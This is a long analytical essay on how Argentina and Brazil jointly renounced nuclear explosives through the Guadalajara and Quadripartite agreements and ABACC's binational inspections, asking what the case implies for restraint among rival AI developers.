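# How Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear explosives together, and what the case implies for rivals in AI

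## Two rival nuclear programmes and what each could have built

Argentina and Brazil are the two largest countries in South America, and for most of the twentieth century each saw the other as its main competitor for influence there. Both began nuclear programmes around 1950 and refused to join the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in which most states have promised not to build such weapons. By the end of the 1970s, their military governments were running secret projects to make materials that can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. Yet in 1991 the two states founded a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), through which each country's engineers inspect the other's plants. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes it as the only two-country agency of its kind in the world.

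This is puzzling because rivals with secret programmes do not usually open them to each other. Neither state had a bomb to give up, so it is also not obvious what they renounced or how much of a sacrifice it was.

The case is often read as an example of conditional restraint, in which one rival gives up a capability on the condition that the other does too. On this reading, each government renounced nuclear explosives only because the other did, and each lost little because they did it together. This interests people who study AI agreements because developers of the most capable systems often argue that they cannot hold back while a rival continues. If two states that distrusted each other once held back together and lost little, other rivals might be able to make the same bargain.

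Whether the reading holds depends first on what the two programmes were.

### Reactor fuel, bomb fuel and the fear of a neighbour

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Many power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium to either level. Kassenova (2014), in *An Evolving Identity*, points out that a state that has reached 20 per cent has already done most of the separation needed to reach 90 per cent.

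Plutonium offers another route to a bomb. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium as it runs, and reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the spent fuel. Without a reprocessing plant, the plutonium stays inside the used fuel rods, mixed with highly radioactive material.

Under safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections to check a country's accounts of its nuclear material and detect any diversion to explosives. In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil accepted safeguards on particular imported plants but refused "full-scope" safeguards, which cover every nuclear installation in a country. Inspectors therefore did not see whatever the two countries built for themselves.

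Both governments also claimed a right to peaceful nuclear explosions, such as blasts to dig canals or harbours. But a device for moving earth is technically the same as a weapon. India showed this on 18 May 1974, when it set off what it called a peaceful device. The charge held about fifteen kilograms of plutonium from a Canadian-designed reactor that used American heavy water, according to Dunlap's longer article, *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* (2022).

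A government may also deliberately practise nuclear hedging, which means keeping the technical means to build a bomb fairly quickly without deciding to build one. From outside, a hedger looks much like a country that only wants to make its own reactor fuel, because both build enrichment plants. That ambiguity can feed a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety frighten another into matching them. If Brazil enriches uranium because it fears Argentina, Argentina then has reason to fear Brazil, even though neither meant to threaten the other.

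How much a government loses by renouncing the bomb depends on whether it cares about absolute or relative gains. A government that cares about absolute gains asks what a bomb would bring it, whatever the neighbour gets. One that cares about relative gains asks whether it would come out ahead of the neighbour. If a government cares only about its lead, and two bombs would cancel each other out, it loses nothing by renouncing together with its rival but could lose a great deal by renouncing alone. The mutual loss is what a state loses if both rivals renounce, compared with both building. The one-sided loss is what it loses if it renounces while its rival builds, also compared with both building. The claim that Argentina and Brazil gave up little because they renounced together means that the mutual loss was small and the one-sided loss was not.

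### Argentina: natural uranium and a hidden plant in Patagonia

Argentina was ahead of Brazil. Its atomic energy commission, founded in 1950, had only four directors while the country had sixteen presidents, and according to Dunlap's article, that continuity helped it build up skill steadily. Argentine engineers built their own research reactors, carried out the feasibility study for the first power plant themselves, and made foreign suppliers use local industry.

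That first plant was Atucha I, a 340-megawatt reactor from the West German firm Siemens. Construction began in 1968, and in 1974 it became Latin America's first working nuclear power station. Argentine officials chose a design that ran on natural uranium because they thought enrichment "beyond the reach of countries like ours", and a reactor that needed enriched fuel would have depended on foreign suppliers, who could cut it off. The design did need heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. By 1970 one of the commission's engineers was looking into how to make it in Argentina in case suppliers became reluctant to sell it. The reactor also produced plutonium as it ran.

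In 1978 Argentina's government announced a pilot reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, outside Buenos Aires. Around the same time it began secret work on uranium enrichment at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The Pilcaniyeu plant used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Argentina's power reactors had no use for enriched uranium, so an outsider could easily take the enrichment plant for a step towards a bomb.

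The secret enrichment work in both countries may have been largely a response to American export restrictions, a less alarming explanation that fits the timing. In 1978 the United States Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which blocked nuclear exports to countries without full-scope safeguards. The introduction to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) favours this explanation. The book contains the transcript of a 2012 conference in Rio de Janeiro at which former officials from both countries went through declassified documents with historians. Argentine planners wanted every stage of the fuel cycle in national hands, whether or not they needed each one yet.

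### Brazil: a German contract and three armed services

Brazil made the opposite technical choice and regretted it. Its military government decided in 1967 to develop a full fuel cycle, but for its first power station, Angra 1, it chose a reactor from the American company Westinghouse that needed enriched uranium from the United States. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission withdrew its guarantee of that fuel. Dunlap's article attributes the withdrawal to the Indian test, whereas Kassenova gives more weight to a shortage of American enrichment capacity and a fight in Washington over privatising the enrichment plants. Under either account, Brazilian officials concluded that they could not rely on the United States for fuel.

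Brazil turned to West Germany, which agreed in 1975 to build up to eight reactors there and hand over the technology for the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment and reprocessing. The United States pressed West Germany hard to cancel the sensitive parts. West Germany kept the deal but offered only one enrichment method, the "jet nozzle", which nobody had yet made work on an industrial scale, and Brazil agreed to safeguards on everything the contract covered. The jet nozzle was a disappointment, and Carlos Feu Alvim, later ABACC's first Brazilian secretary, told Kassenova that even in the best case it would have been uneconomical.

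In the late 1970s, Brazil's armed forces persuaded the government to start a second, secret effort, which Brazilians later called the parallel programme. The air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers. The army wanted a graphite reactor, a type suited to making plutonium. The navy wanted centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift to the wall, for a nuclear-powered submarine project. A research institute at the University of São Paulo worked on reprocessing.

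Spektor (2015) studied declassified files and interviews with officials in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*. By his account, each service had its own laboratories, staff and budget because the services were competing for scarce money. No overall plan connected their projects, even though together they looked like an attempt to try every route to a bomb at once. The navy, which won the competition for money, argued against building weapons. By Kassenova's figures, 60 engineers and 120 technicians worked on the navy's share of the projects.

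### Why both refused the treaties

The NPT divides the world into five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 and everyone else. Governments in Buenos Aires and Brasília regarded this as a permanent ranking. Julio Carasales, an Argentine ambassador, called it "the disarmament of the disarmed" in the title of a book. Argentine diplomats complained at the United Nations for sixteen years that, under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons had to accept controls on their technology while the countries with nuclear weapons kept their arsenals (Dunlap 2017).

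The resentment could outweigh the rivalry. When Washington tried to stop the German deal with Brazil, Argentina's ambassador to Canada, Esteban Takacs, told his Brazilian counterpart that Argentina should support Brazil because Argentina's programme would be the next target. Kassenova takes the story from archival work by the historian Carlo Patti.

With the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, the two governments were subtler. They helped to negotiate it. Their delegations insisted on a right to peaceful nuclear explosions and inserted a complicated clause that made it much harder for the treaty to take effect. Argentina then signed and did not ratify. Brazil signed and ratified but declared that it would follow the treaty only once every eligible country had joined, as Freire Junior, Hurtado and colleagues (2015), in *Nuclear Weapons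 in Regional Contexts*, explain. Cuba stayed out until the early 2000s, so for decades nobody could meet that condition. (Dunlap writes in his ABACC article that neither country ratified at the time and blames a quarrel over dams. The version with a conditional Brazilian ratification is more exact.)

Resentment of an unequal treaty and fear of losing access to technology could explain why Argentina and Brazil rejected the NPT, even if neither wanted a bomb. Their insistence on the right to peaceful nuclear explosions is harder to explain that way. A country that reserves the right to set off a nuclear device is also reserving the right to build one, which looks like hedging at the least.

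### How far each was from a bomb

In 1979 neither state had the material for a weapon or a working plant to produce it. Argentina had plutonium in Atucha's spent fuel but no way to extract it. Brazil had a power station under construction, a German process that did not work, and a naval project a few months old.

Over the next five years, Brazil made progress on a laboratory scale. The navy had two centrifuges by 1981 and nine by 1984. Producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. If each of the nine machines had managed ten units a year, which is generous for early models, the navy would have needed more than half a century. This rough estimate somewhat understates Brazil's capability, because people who can build nine working centrifuges have learned much of what they need to build a thousand. Freire Junior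 and colleagues date the start of operations at Aramar, the navy's enrichment site, to 1982, but the government did not fully disclose it until 1988.

Argentina announced in November 1983 that it had mastered uranium enrichment at Pilcaniyeu. In its first year, the plant produced a few tons of slightly enriched uranium, far below weapons grade. Freire Junior and colleagues write that none of the increasingly ambitious plutonium projects at Ezeiza in the 1970s came to fruition.

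Some outsiders at the time thought the danger was closer. Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015) quotes a US National Intelligence Estimate of 8 September 1982, which warned that a nuclear device in one country could prompt the other to seek a weapon as fast as possible. In 1984 the American analyst Leonard Spector judged that both states were just a few years from acquiring weapons. The chronology in Mallea and colleagues also lists a report of October 1983 in which the CIA found no evidence of a weapons programme in Brazil. It includes an assessment from the Falklands War of 1982 in which Brazilian intelligence could not determine whether Argentina had the capacity or the will to build a device.

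Intentions are less clear than capacities, at least in Brazil. Spektor told Kassenova that officers offered the country's leaders a weapons option at least three times and never got approval. The offers seem to have come from groups in the air force. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported deep shafts at an air force site in the Cachimbo mountains, apparently for nuclear tests. The government denied that purpose until 1990, when President Fernando Collor symbolically closed one of them. Because a test shaft is useless without a device to put in it, the shafts are weak evidence of how close Brazil was to having one, but they do suggest that someone in the military was planning for a test. In the surviving documents, Spektor finds an effort aimed at low-level enrichment, with highly enriched uranium a distant and undefined prospect.

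Either state would probably have needed several years to build a bomb after a political decision to do so, and for most of this period Brazil would probably have needed longer than Argentina. These estimates of time could be wrong by years. There is no good evidence that either state made that decision. Dunlap reports in his dissertation that most files on the Brazilian military's programme remain closed and that a handful of senior diplomats control access to the sensitive folders in Argentina. His wording also leaves unclear how far either government pursued a weapon. The abstract refers to "early-stage weapons development programs" that both states had ended by 1995, but the introduction holds that neither government seriously pursued a weapon.

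Historians also disagree about how much the two states feared each other. Their worst quarrel of the 1970s was over water. Brazil and Paraguay were building the huge Itaipu Dam on the Paraná River, less than ten miles from the Argentine border and just upstream of a dam that Argentina was planning at Corpus. Some scholars see the nuclear programmes as part of the same contest, a security dilemma in which each side guarded against the possibility that the other would build a bomb. Others argue that mutual fear was never strong enough for that, and that the two governments worried more about Washington.

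The newer archival work favours the second view. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that the political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Mallea and colleagues write that neither side seems to have seriously expected the other to be able to build a bomb soon. Both findings draw on the same conference in Rio, so they are not independent, and the editors warn that retired officials tend to remember the cooperation as smoother than it was. Both countries' armed forces did keep contingency plans for a war with the other.

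Still, if the second school is even roughly right, the common reading of the case has a problem. Two governments that did not much fear each other's bomb had little need to make their own restraint conditional on the other's. Each may have given up little by renouncing the bomb jointly because a bomb was worth little to it, in which case it would also have given up little by renouncing the bomb alone.

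Nineteen years passed between the dam settlement and full membership of the NPT. Most of the dates below come from the chronology by Mallea and colleagues and a list of agreements in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 1979 | Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay settle the dispute over the Itaipu and Corpus dams |
| May 1980 | Argentina and Brazil, both under military rule, sign their first nuclear cooperation agreement |
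| November 1983 | Argentina announces enrichment at Pilcaniyeu, after telling Brazil |
| November 1985 | Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney, both civilians, sign a joint declaration on nuclear policy |
| July 1987 | Sarney visits Pilcaniyeu |
| September 1987 | Brazil announces that it can enrich uranium, after telling Argentina |
| April 1988 | Alfonsín visits Aramar, and the joint working group becomes a permanent committee |
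| October 1988 | Brazil's new constitution bans non-peaceful uses of nuclear energy |
| November 1990 | Presidents Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor declare a common nuclear policy and a shared accounting system |
| 18 July 1991 | The Guadalajara Agreement limits both states to peaceful uses and creates ABACC |
| 13 December 1991 | Both states, ABACC and the IAEA sign the Quadripartite Agreement on safeguards |
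| 4 March 1994 | The Quadripartite Agreement enters into force |
| 1994 | The Treaty of Tlatelolco becomes fully binding on both states |
| 1995 | Argentina joins the NPT |
| 1998 | Brazil joins the NPT |

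## What the agreements of 1990 to 1998 oblige each state to do

A bargain between two states is conditional in law only if one side's breach or withdrawal releases the other. Otherwise each state owes its duties independently, even if both signed the same treaty. The clauses on breach, withdrawal and duration in the agreements between Argentina and Brazil made their bargain strongly conditional in 1991, but much less so by 1998.

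### The declaration at Foz do Iguaçu

On 28 November 1990, Presidents Menem and Collor met in the Brazilian border town of Foz do Iguaçu and declared a common nuclear policy. *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina* (Burns, 1990) provides the text in Spanish and English. Burns circulated it to members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission the week after their chairman obtained a copy in the region.

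The presidents approved a Common System of Accounting and Control, a shared set of rules for recording nuclear material and checking the records. It was to apply to every nuclear activity in both countries. Officials had 45 days to exchange lists of all their nuclear installations and declarations of the material each country held, make the first inspections of each other's central registers, and show the record-keeping system to the IAEA. The two governments were also to negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA based on the common system.

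These exchanges were conditional, since either side could hold back its list until the other's was ready. But the declaration has no clause on what happens if one side cheats or leaves, and it contains no new ban. The preamble refers to exclusively peaceful use and to the joint declarations of the 1980s, and the decisions that follow are all about accounts, inspections and negotiations.

The English and Spanish versions differ on when the two governments would work to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force. The English has "pending" the agreement with the IAEA, that is, without waiting for it, while the Spanish has "una vez concluido", once the agreement was concluded. The English is a translation, so the Spanish is the better guide, and events followed the Spanish order. The governments first settled how inspection would work, using a system they had designed themselves, and then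 accepted the treaty in full.

According to a Wilson Center publication, President Collor of Brazil renounced peaceful nuclear explosions in a speech at the United Nations in September 1990, before the presidents met. As Bins (2010) notes in *Os instrumentos jurídicos de salvaguardas nucleares instituídos pelo acordo*, the 1988 constitution had already limited nuclear energy to peaceful ends, but a government could still have called an explosion peaceful. Collor closed that gap ten months before Brazil had any treaty with Argentina on the subject, although a speech is easier to take back than a treaty.

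### The Guadalajara Agreement

The two foreign ministers signed the bilateral treaty on 18 July 1991, during a summit in Mexico. The Brazilian foreign ministry's *Resenha de Política Exterior do Brasil* (1991) contains the full Portuguese text. The treaty took effect when the two states exchanged their ratifications (Article XX), so its duties began for both at the same time.

Under Article I, each state must use its nuclear material and plants only for peaceful purposes. It must prohibit and prevent the testing, use, manufacture or acquisition of nuclear weapons on its territory, and must not take part in these activities in any way. The ban also covers receiving, storing or installing a weapon, so neither state can host an ally's bombs.

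The third paragraph of Article I also bans every other nuclear explosive device, including "peaceful" ones, because nobody can at present tell a peaceful device from a weapon by technical means. The ban holds for as long as "a referida limitação técnica" (that technical limitation) lasts. On paper, the two states only suspended the right to peaceful explosions, which both had defended since the 1960s. The right could return if somebody invented a nuclear explosive that could dig a canal but could not be used as a weapon. That is so unlikely that the proviso looks like a way of saving face. In a press note on the agreement, the Brazilian ministry said the ban gave legal substance to the decision Collor had already announced at the UN, which suggests that the ministry did not see it as a concession won from Argentina.

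Article II of the agreement preserves both states' "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful ends, and allows each to protect its industrial, technological and commercial secrets. The article does not mention enrichment, but the annex has accounting begin once material is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, which implies that enrichment will continue. No clause limits how much uranium a state may enrich or to what level, and none forbids reprocessing.

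Article III protects nuclear propulsion for any vehicle, including submarines, on the ground that propulsion is a peaceful application, though this stretches the word "peaceful" when the vehicle is a warship. Under Article IV of the annex, once a state assigns nuclear material to a submarine, inspections of that material, access to its accounts and reports on it all stop until the material returns to other uses. During that time, ABACC records only the material's total quantity and composition.

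Everything else goes under the common system, which covers all nuclear material in all activities of both states (Article IV of the treaty). ABACC administers the system by sending each country's inspectors to the other's plants (Article XIII), and the post of secretary alternates yearly between an Argentine and a Brazilian (Article XII). A commission of four, two from each country, supervises ABACC (Article X). If the commission learns of an anomaly, it tells the state concerned, which must correct the anomaly. If it learns that a state has broken the agreement, it informs both governments (Article XI). The commission writes its own rules of procedure, and the treaty has no provision for a tied vote.

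Under Article XIX, a serious breach by one party entitles the other to end the agreement, or to suspend all or part of it, and to notify the secretaries-general of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The agreement does not define a serious breach, and Article XVIII leaves disagreements about interpretation to diplomacy, with no arbitrator. Each state would therefore judge for itself whether the other's breach was serious enough. The injured state could also respond without ending the agreement, for example by shutting out the other's inspectors while keeping the ban on weapons.

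Article XIX gives Argentina and Brazil much the same remedy they would have had without it. The general law of treaties, as codified in Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, already lets one party to a two-party treaty end or suspend it after a material breach by the other. Article XIX is therefore weaker evidence of a conditional bargain than it seems. The important decision came earlier, when the two states chose to make the promise to each other in a treaty with only two parties.

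The two states were also cautious in Article XXII. The agreement has no end date, but either state can leave by sending the other a diplomatic note, which takes effect six months after it arrives. The departing state need not give a reason, so it could leave because its neighbour worried it or because a new government disliked the agreement.

Six months' notice was short compared with the several years that either country would probably have needed to build a bomb. A government that received notice would have been released from its promise on the same day as the government that gave it, so neither ran much risk of remaining bound while the other openly built a weapon. Either could suffer a serious one-sided loss only if its rival cheated without getting caught, and that depended on inspection.

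### The Quadripartite Agreement

The bilateral treaty signed at Guadalajara made Argentina and Brazil accountable only to each other. The Quadripartite Agreement, signed in Vienna on 13 December 1991, also makes them accountable to the IAEA. The text is in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). In Article 1 both states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all nuclear activities, on their territory or under their control anywhere. Both had refused these full-scope safeguards in the 1970s. The safeguards serve only to verify that nobody diverts the material to nuclear explosives. The agreement does not itself ban building a bomb, because the bilateral treaty already does.

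Under Article 2, ABACC applies the common system and the IAEA verifies the system's findings, partly through independent measurements and observations. The IAEA must take account of how technically effective the system is, and the two agencies must avoid unnecessary duplication (Article 3). ABACC supplies the IAEA with information about material and plants (Article 7) and had to send an opening inventory within thirty days of the end of the month in which the agreement took effect (Article 60).

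The independent measurements matter because the two governments could agree to overlook each other's secrets. A purely bilateral inspectorate would then be useless to everyone else, and perhaps to the governments' own successors.

The states also kept some protection against the IAEA. Either government can ask the IAEA to study sensitive design information on the state's own premises or at ABACC, so that the drawings stay there (Article 7). They can also object to particular inspectors, but repeated refusals that would impede inspections go to the IAEA's Board of Governors (Article 8). Safeguards must not hamper economic and technological development (Article 4).

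Article 13 covers nuclear propulsion and is stricter than the bilateral annex. A state that wants to put nuclear material in a submarine must inform the IAEA through ABACC and make clear that it will not use the material for explosives while the special procedures apply. It must then make an arrangement with the IAEA that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which those procedures apply. Ordinary safeguards resume as soon as the material goes back to another use. The IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material throughout, but the arrangement must not involve IAEA approval or classified knowledge of the activity.

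It is unclear how much inspectors would see under such an arrangement. In a book that grew out of a 2020 study for the Brazilian foreign ministry's senior training course, Böhlke tries to anticipate the legal and political difficulties of negotiating one.

If the Board decides that some action by a state or by ABACC is essential and urgent for verification, it can call for that action without delay, even during a dispute over the agreement (Article 14). If it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that there has been no diversion, it can report this to the IAEA's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, as the IAEA's Statute provides (Article 15). The Board does not have to prove that anyone took material for a bomb, but it must give the state a reasonable chance to reassure it. Arbitrators can hear most disputes under the agreement, but not a dispute over such a finding (Article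 22).

Article 15 does not release Brazil from its duties if the Board reports Argentina, so the penalty for cheating here is no longer the neighbour's freedom to cheat back.

Article 26 also makes the duration of the Quadripartite Agreement conditional on both states remaining parties to the Guadalajara Agreement. Under the original terms, either government could therefore end the new international safeguards in both countries by sending the other a note and waiting six months.

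Article 23 suspends the IAEA's older safeguards agreements only while the new agreement is in force. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between the Agency and Argentina* (1995) records one such suspension, of safeguards under a 1973 agreement. If the new agreement had collapsed, the older ones would have applied again with the same gaps, so Argentina and Brazil would still have had some inspectors.

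### Duties that no longer depend on the neighbour

Brazil ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco in January 1968 on the condition that every eligible country join. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Decreto 1246* (1994), which put the treaty into effect in Brazil, records that on 30 May 1994 Brazil deposited a declaration waiving this condition. The treaty came into force for Brazil that day, together with amendments of 1990, 1991 and 1992. Cuba had still not joined, so Brazil accepted the regional ban without the universal membership it had insisted on 26 years earlier. Argentina also came fully under the treaty in 1994.

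The NPT closed the gap in the Guadalajara Agreement for Argentina in 1995 and for Brazil in 1998. Under its Article II, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to make or acquire them or "other nuclear explosive devices". This ban applies even if technology can distinguish peaceful nuclear explosives from weapons. Article III also obliges each such state to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material.

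For three years, Argentina had duties under the NPT that Brazil did not. This put Argentina at little risk, because Brazil was already under the bilateral and regional bans. Still, a government that insisted on strict reciprocity would have waited for Brazil to join. Costa connects the accessions with a shift in the 1990s towards building credibility and commercial integration. In pursuing those aims, each state was addressing many countries besides its neighbour.

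The link between the two treaties of 1991 also loosened. In 1997 Argentina and the IAEA modified the safeguards agreement through an exchange of letters, which is listed among the revisions in the IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina*. Safeguards now stay on Argentina while it is a party to at least one of the Guadalajara Agreement, the Treaty of Tlatelolco and the NPT. Before the letters, Brazil could have ended the IAEA's full-scope inspections in Argentina by withdrawing from the bilateral treaty, but its withdrawal alone would no longer do so. If the Quadripartite Agreement lapsed, Brazil would also still owe the IAEA full safeguards under Article III of the NPT.

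Argentina's law on nuclear activity, available as CEPAL's *Ley 24804*, also requires nuclear policy to comply strictly with the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the NPT and the Quadripartite Agreement. This requirement does not depend on Brazil's conduct, although it could hardly remain in force if the treaties ended. Argentina's nuclear regulator marked 31 years of the Quadripartite Agreement in a statement carried by ENULA (2025) and described it as the commitment that shapes international safeguards in the country.

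These commitments are still partly conditional. Article X of the NPT lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the Treaty of Tlatelolco has a similar clause. A Brazilian bomb would count as such an event for Argentina. But a state that leaves the NPT must explain its reasons to the Security Council and every other party, whereas the Guadalajara Agreement requires only a note to the other country. Until a state withdraws, it remains bound by the ban even if its neighbour has left.

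This makes the case harder to use as a model of conditional restraint. Restraint was strictly conditional for only a few years. If each government's restraint had depended on the other's, the later treaties would have been reckless, since they made it harder to respond in kind. Both governments seem to have thought they were giving up very little by then.

### What they gave up and what they kept

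Taken together, the agreements required each state to give up:

- building, testing, acquiring or hosting nuclear weapons (Guadalajara, Article I);
- nuclear explosions for civil purposes, at first only while nobody could distinguish them from weapons and later, under the NPT, without that limit;
- running home-built plants out of inspectors' sight (Guadalajara, Article IV; Quadripartite, Article 1);
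- keeping the rival's engineers out of those plants (Guadalajara, Article XIII);
- the old diplomatic position, which for Brazil included waiting for the whole region and for both included refusing the NPT.

Each state kept:

- uranium enrichment, with no ceiling on quantity or level;
- reprocessing, and stocks of plutonium or highly enriched uranium as long as inspectors could account for them;
- nuclear-powered submarines, with special treatment for their fuel (Guadalajara, Article III; Quadripartite, Article 13);
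- industrial and technological secrets (Guadalajara, Articles II and XIV);
- a way out of every treaty.

The two governments renounced the option of building nuclear explosives and the secrecy that would have made building them easier. Neither is known to have decided to build any. No clause obliged either state to close a plant, hand over material or dismiss an engineer, and the enrichment plants at Pilcaniyeu and Aramar could keep operating with inspectors in them.

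Secrecy was probably worth more to each state than the option to build a bomb, because a government that builds one in full view of its neighbour gives the neighbour time to copy it or bring in outside powers. Better inspection reduces what a state could gain by building secretly while its rival keeps its word. Both states therefore gave up something valuable when they opened all their plants to inspection, but each also gained a view of the other's plants.

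The last concession on the list is hard to measure. Some diplomats may have minded joining a treaty they had long denounced as unequal more than losing a weapons option they had never wanted. The neighbour's signature did little to make joining easier, since the diplomats' complaint was about the five nuclear powers.

A sceptic could reply that even the weapons option survived, because a state that keeps enriching uranium stays closer to being able to make a bomb. The physics supports this. Brazil's fuel plant at Resende enriches uranium to 3.5 per cent, according to Bins. By the standard formula for separative work, reaching that level takes roughly seven-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. If a plant needed a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium, it could do so in three or four months from a large enough stock of reactor fuel, assuming that its operators could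 rearrange the machines quickly. That is shorter than the notice period in the Guadalajara Agreement. None of the treaties caps the level of enrichment, so a state could even produce weapons-grade uranium under inspection, perhaps for a submarine, without breaking a rule.

The hedge did change, however. In 1985 each country had an enrichment project that the other could not properly inspect. After 1994 two agencies measured the nuclear material in both countries, with the stated aim of detecting any diversion in time and deterring it through the risk of early detection (Quadripartite, Article 29). An attempt to build a bomb quickly would have been visible, and the neighbour could have responded with its own enrichment programme. Each country kept a hedge that would be useful if the world turned hostile over several years, but lost much of its ability to surprise the other. Submarine fuel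 is an exception, because the ordinary inspections do not apply to it.

So the sceptic is largely right that the two states renounced little, which limits what the case can prove about rivals giving up a dangerous capability. Argentina and Brazil kept the capability, but promised not to finish a weapon and stopped hiding work that could lead to one. Each could resume if the other did. Under those terms, it is not surprising that both lost little. They never signed a treaty obliging them to shut their enrichment plants, which would have been a much harder test.

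## How the joint inspections have worked since 1992

Argentina and Brazil kept their enrichment plants, so each depends on inspectors to know how the other uses its plants. ABACC began inspecting in 1992 and has never publicly accused either state of breaking its promise. That record could mean that inspection deterred both governments from cheating, or that neither wanted to cheat.

### Who inspects whom

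ABACC pairs an Argentine with a Brazilian in almost every job. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), six officers from each country run the secretariat in Rio de Janeiro, with eleven support staff. The officers work in binational pairs on the main technical jobs, such as planning inspections and analysing accounts. The commission of four, which ranks above the secretariat, sets the guidelines.

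The inspectors are engineers and technicians who have ordinary jobs in their own country's nuclear industry and are not on ABACC's staff. Their government nominates them, the commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them up for missions in the other country. In 2024 it called up 28 of the 47 Argentines on its list and 27 of the 53 Brazilians. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of ABACC's two planning directors, told Dunlap in 2014 that these inspectors know the technology of the plants they visit well, whereas IAEA inspectors may not know it in detail.

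The drawback is that the two countries' nuclear engineers form a small community. An inspector may hope to work one day with the people he is checking, and a government that preferred not to find anything could nominate inspectors who would not look hard. The IAEA's separate measurements are the main protection against both risks.

ABACC and the IAEA carry out joint inspections, some of them unannounced, and share cameras, seals and measuring instruments. In 2024, ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. At four power reactors, equipment sends data on its own condition to headquarters, so that technicians can repair a fault before inspectors lose track of the material. In one course on Brazil's enrichment plants, ABACC trained six of its own inspectors alongside six from the IAEA. ABACC has no laboratory, so an Argentine laboratory may analyse a sample from Brazil,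 or the other way round.

The figures for 2025 below come from ABACC's website, and those for 2024 from its annual report.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities under safeguards | 75 | 75 |
| Inspections | 112 | 119 |
| Inspectors on the list | 100 | 98 |
| Surveillance cameras owned by ABACC | 47 | 45 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 49 | 45 |
| Nuclear material, in "significant quantities" | 4,655 | 4,780 |

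The 2024 report lists 76 facilities in its summary but 75 in its detailed table. Two-thirds of them are in Argentina, but Brazil accounted for 387 of the year's 543 inspector-days, partly because the transfer of spent fuel at the Angra 2 power station kept inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. Brazil had 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections, probably because of its centrifuge plants. Inspectors also made 61 visits in 2024 to check that plants matched their declared designs.

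The latest published budget figure, from Dunlap in 2022, is about $5 million a year, or less than $70,000 per facility. The two governments split it equally. The true cost is probably higher, since the inspectors' regular employers lose their labour while they are away, but it is small compared with the cost of a nuclear programme.

### Balancing the books, with invented figures

Inspectors check nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The operator keeps a ledger of everything that enters and leaves a plant, and inspectors periodically count and measure what is there. The gap between the ledger and the count is the "material unaccounted for":

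**opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for**

Suppose a plant makes reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4 per cent. It starts the year with 20,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 50,000 and ships 48,500. According to its ledger, it should end the year with 21,500 kilograms, but the inspectors find 21,420. The material unaccounted for is 80 kilograms.

The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive device. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would first need further enrichment. The missing 80 kilograms contain 3.2 kilograms of uranium-235, about 4% of the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium.

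The gap may not mean that any uranium has been lost, because scales and samples are never exact and some uranium sticks to pipes and filters. If the typical measurement error is 0.3 per cent of the material passing through, it comes to 150 kilograms here, so a gap of 80 kilograms is unremarkable. A full significant quantity would be 1,875 kilograms of this uranium, which is more than twelve times the typical figure and too much to explain as measurement error.

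A more patient thief could take 100 kilograms a year and stay within the measurement error each time, but he would need almost nineteen years to collect one significant quantity. The losses would begin to stand out after about a decade if the errors varied at random from year to year, but they might not if the same scale read wrong in the same direction every year. In a larger plant handling 1,000 tonnes a year, the typical error would cover 120 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than a significant quantity. Neither Argentina nor Brazil is known to run a fuel plant that large.

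Much of the material in the two countries' total of 4,780 significant quantities is plutonium inside spent fuel, or uranium that would need further enrichment, so they do not have material ready for 4,780 bombs.

Because the accounts cover only declared material, an operator could bring undeclared uranium into a declared enrichment plant, enrich it to weapons grade and remove it without creating a discrepancy. Inspectors guard against this by making unannounced visits and wiping surfaces for stray particles, whose composition shows the uranium's level of enrichment. ABACC's inspectors took 56 of these environmental samples in 2024.

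Inspectors have no such defence at a secret plant, because they do not know where it is. A state with its own uranium ore could mine, purify and enrich it in secret while the accounts at all 75 declared facilities remained accurate. Iraq, a member of the NPT, ran undeclared enrichment work in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors checked its declared material, and the IAEA learned how much it had missed only after the Gulf War of 1991.

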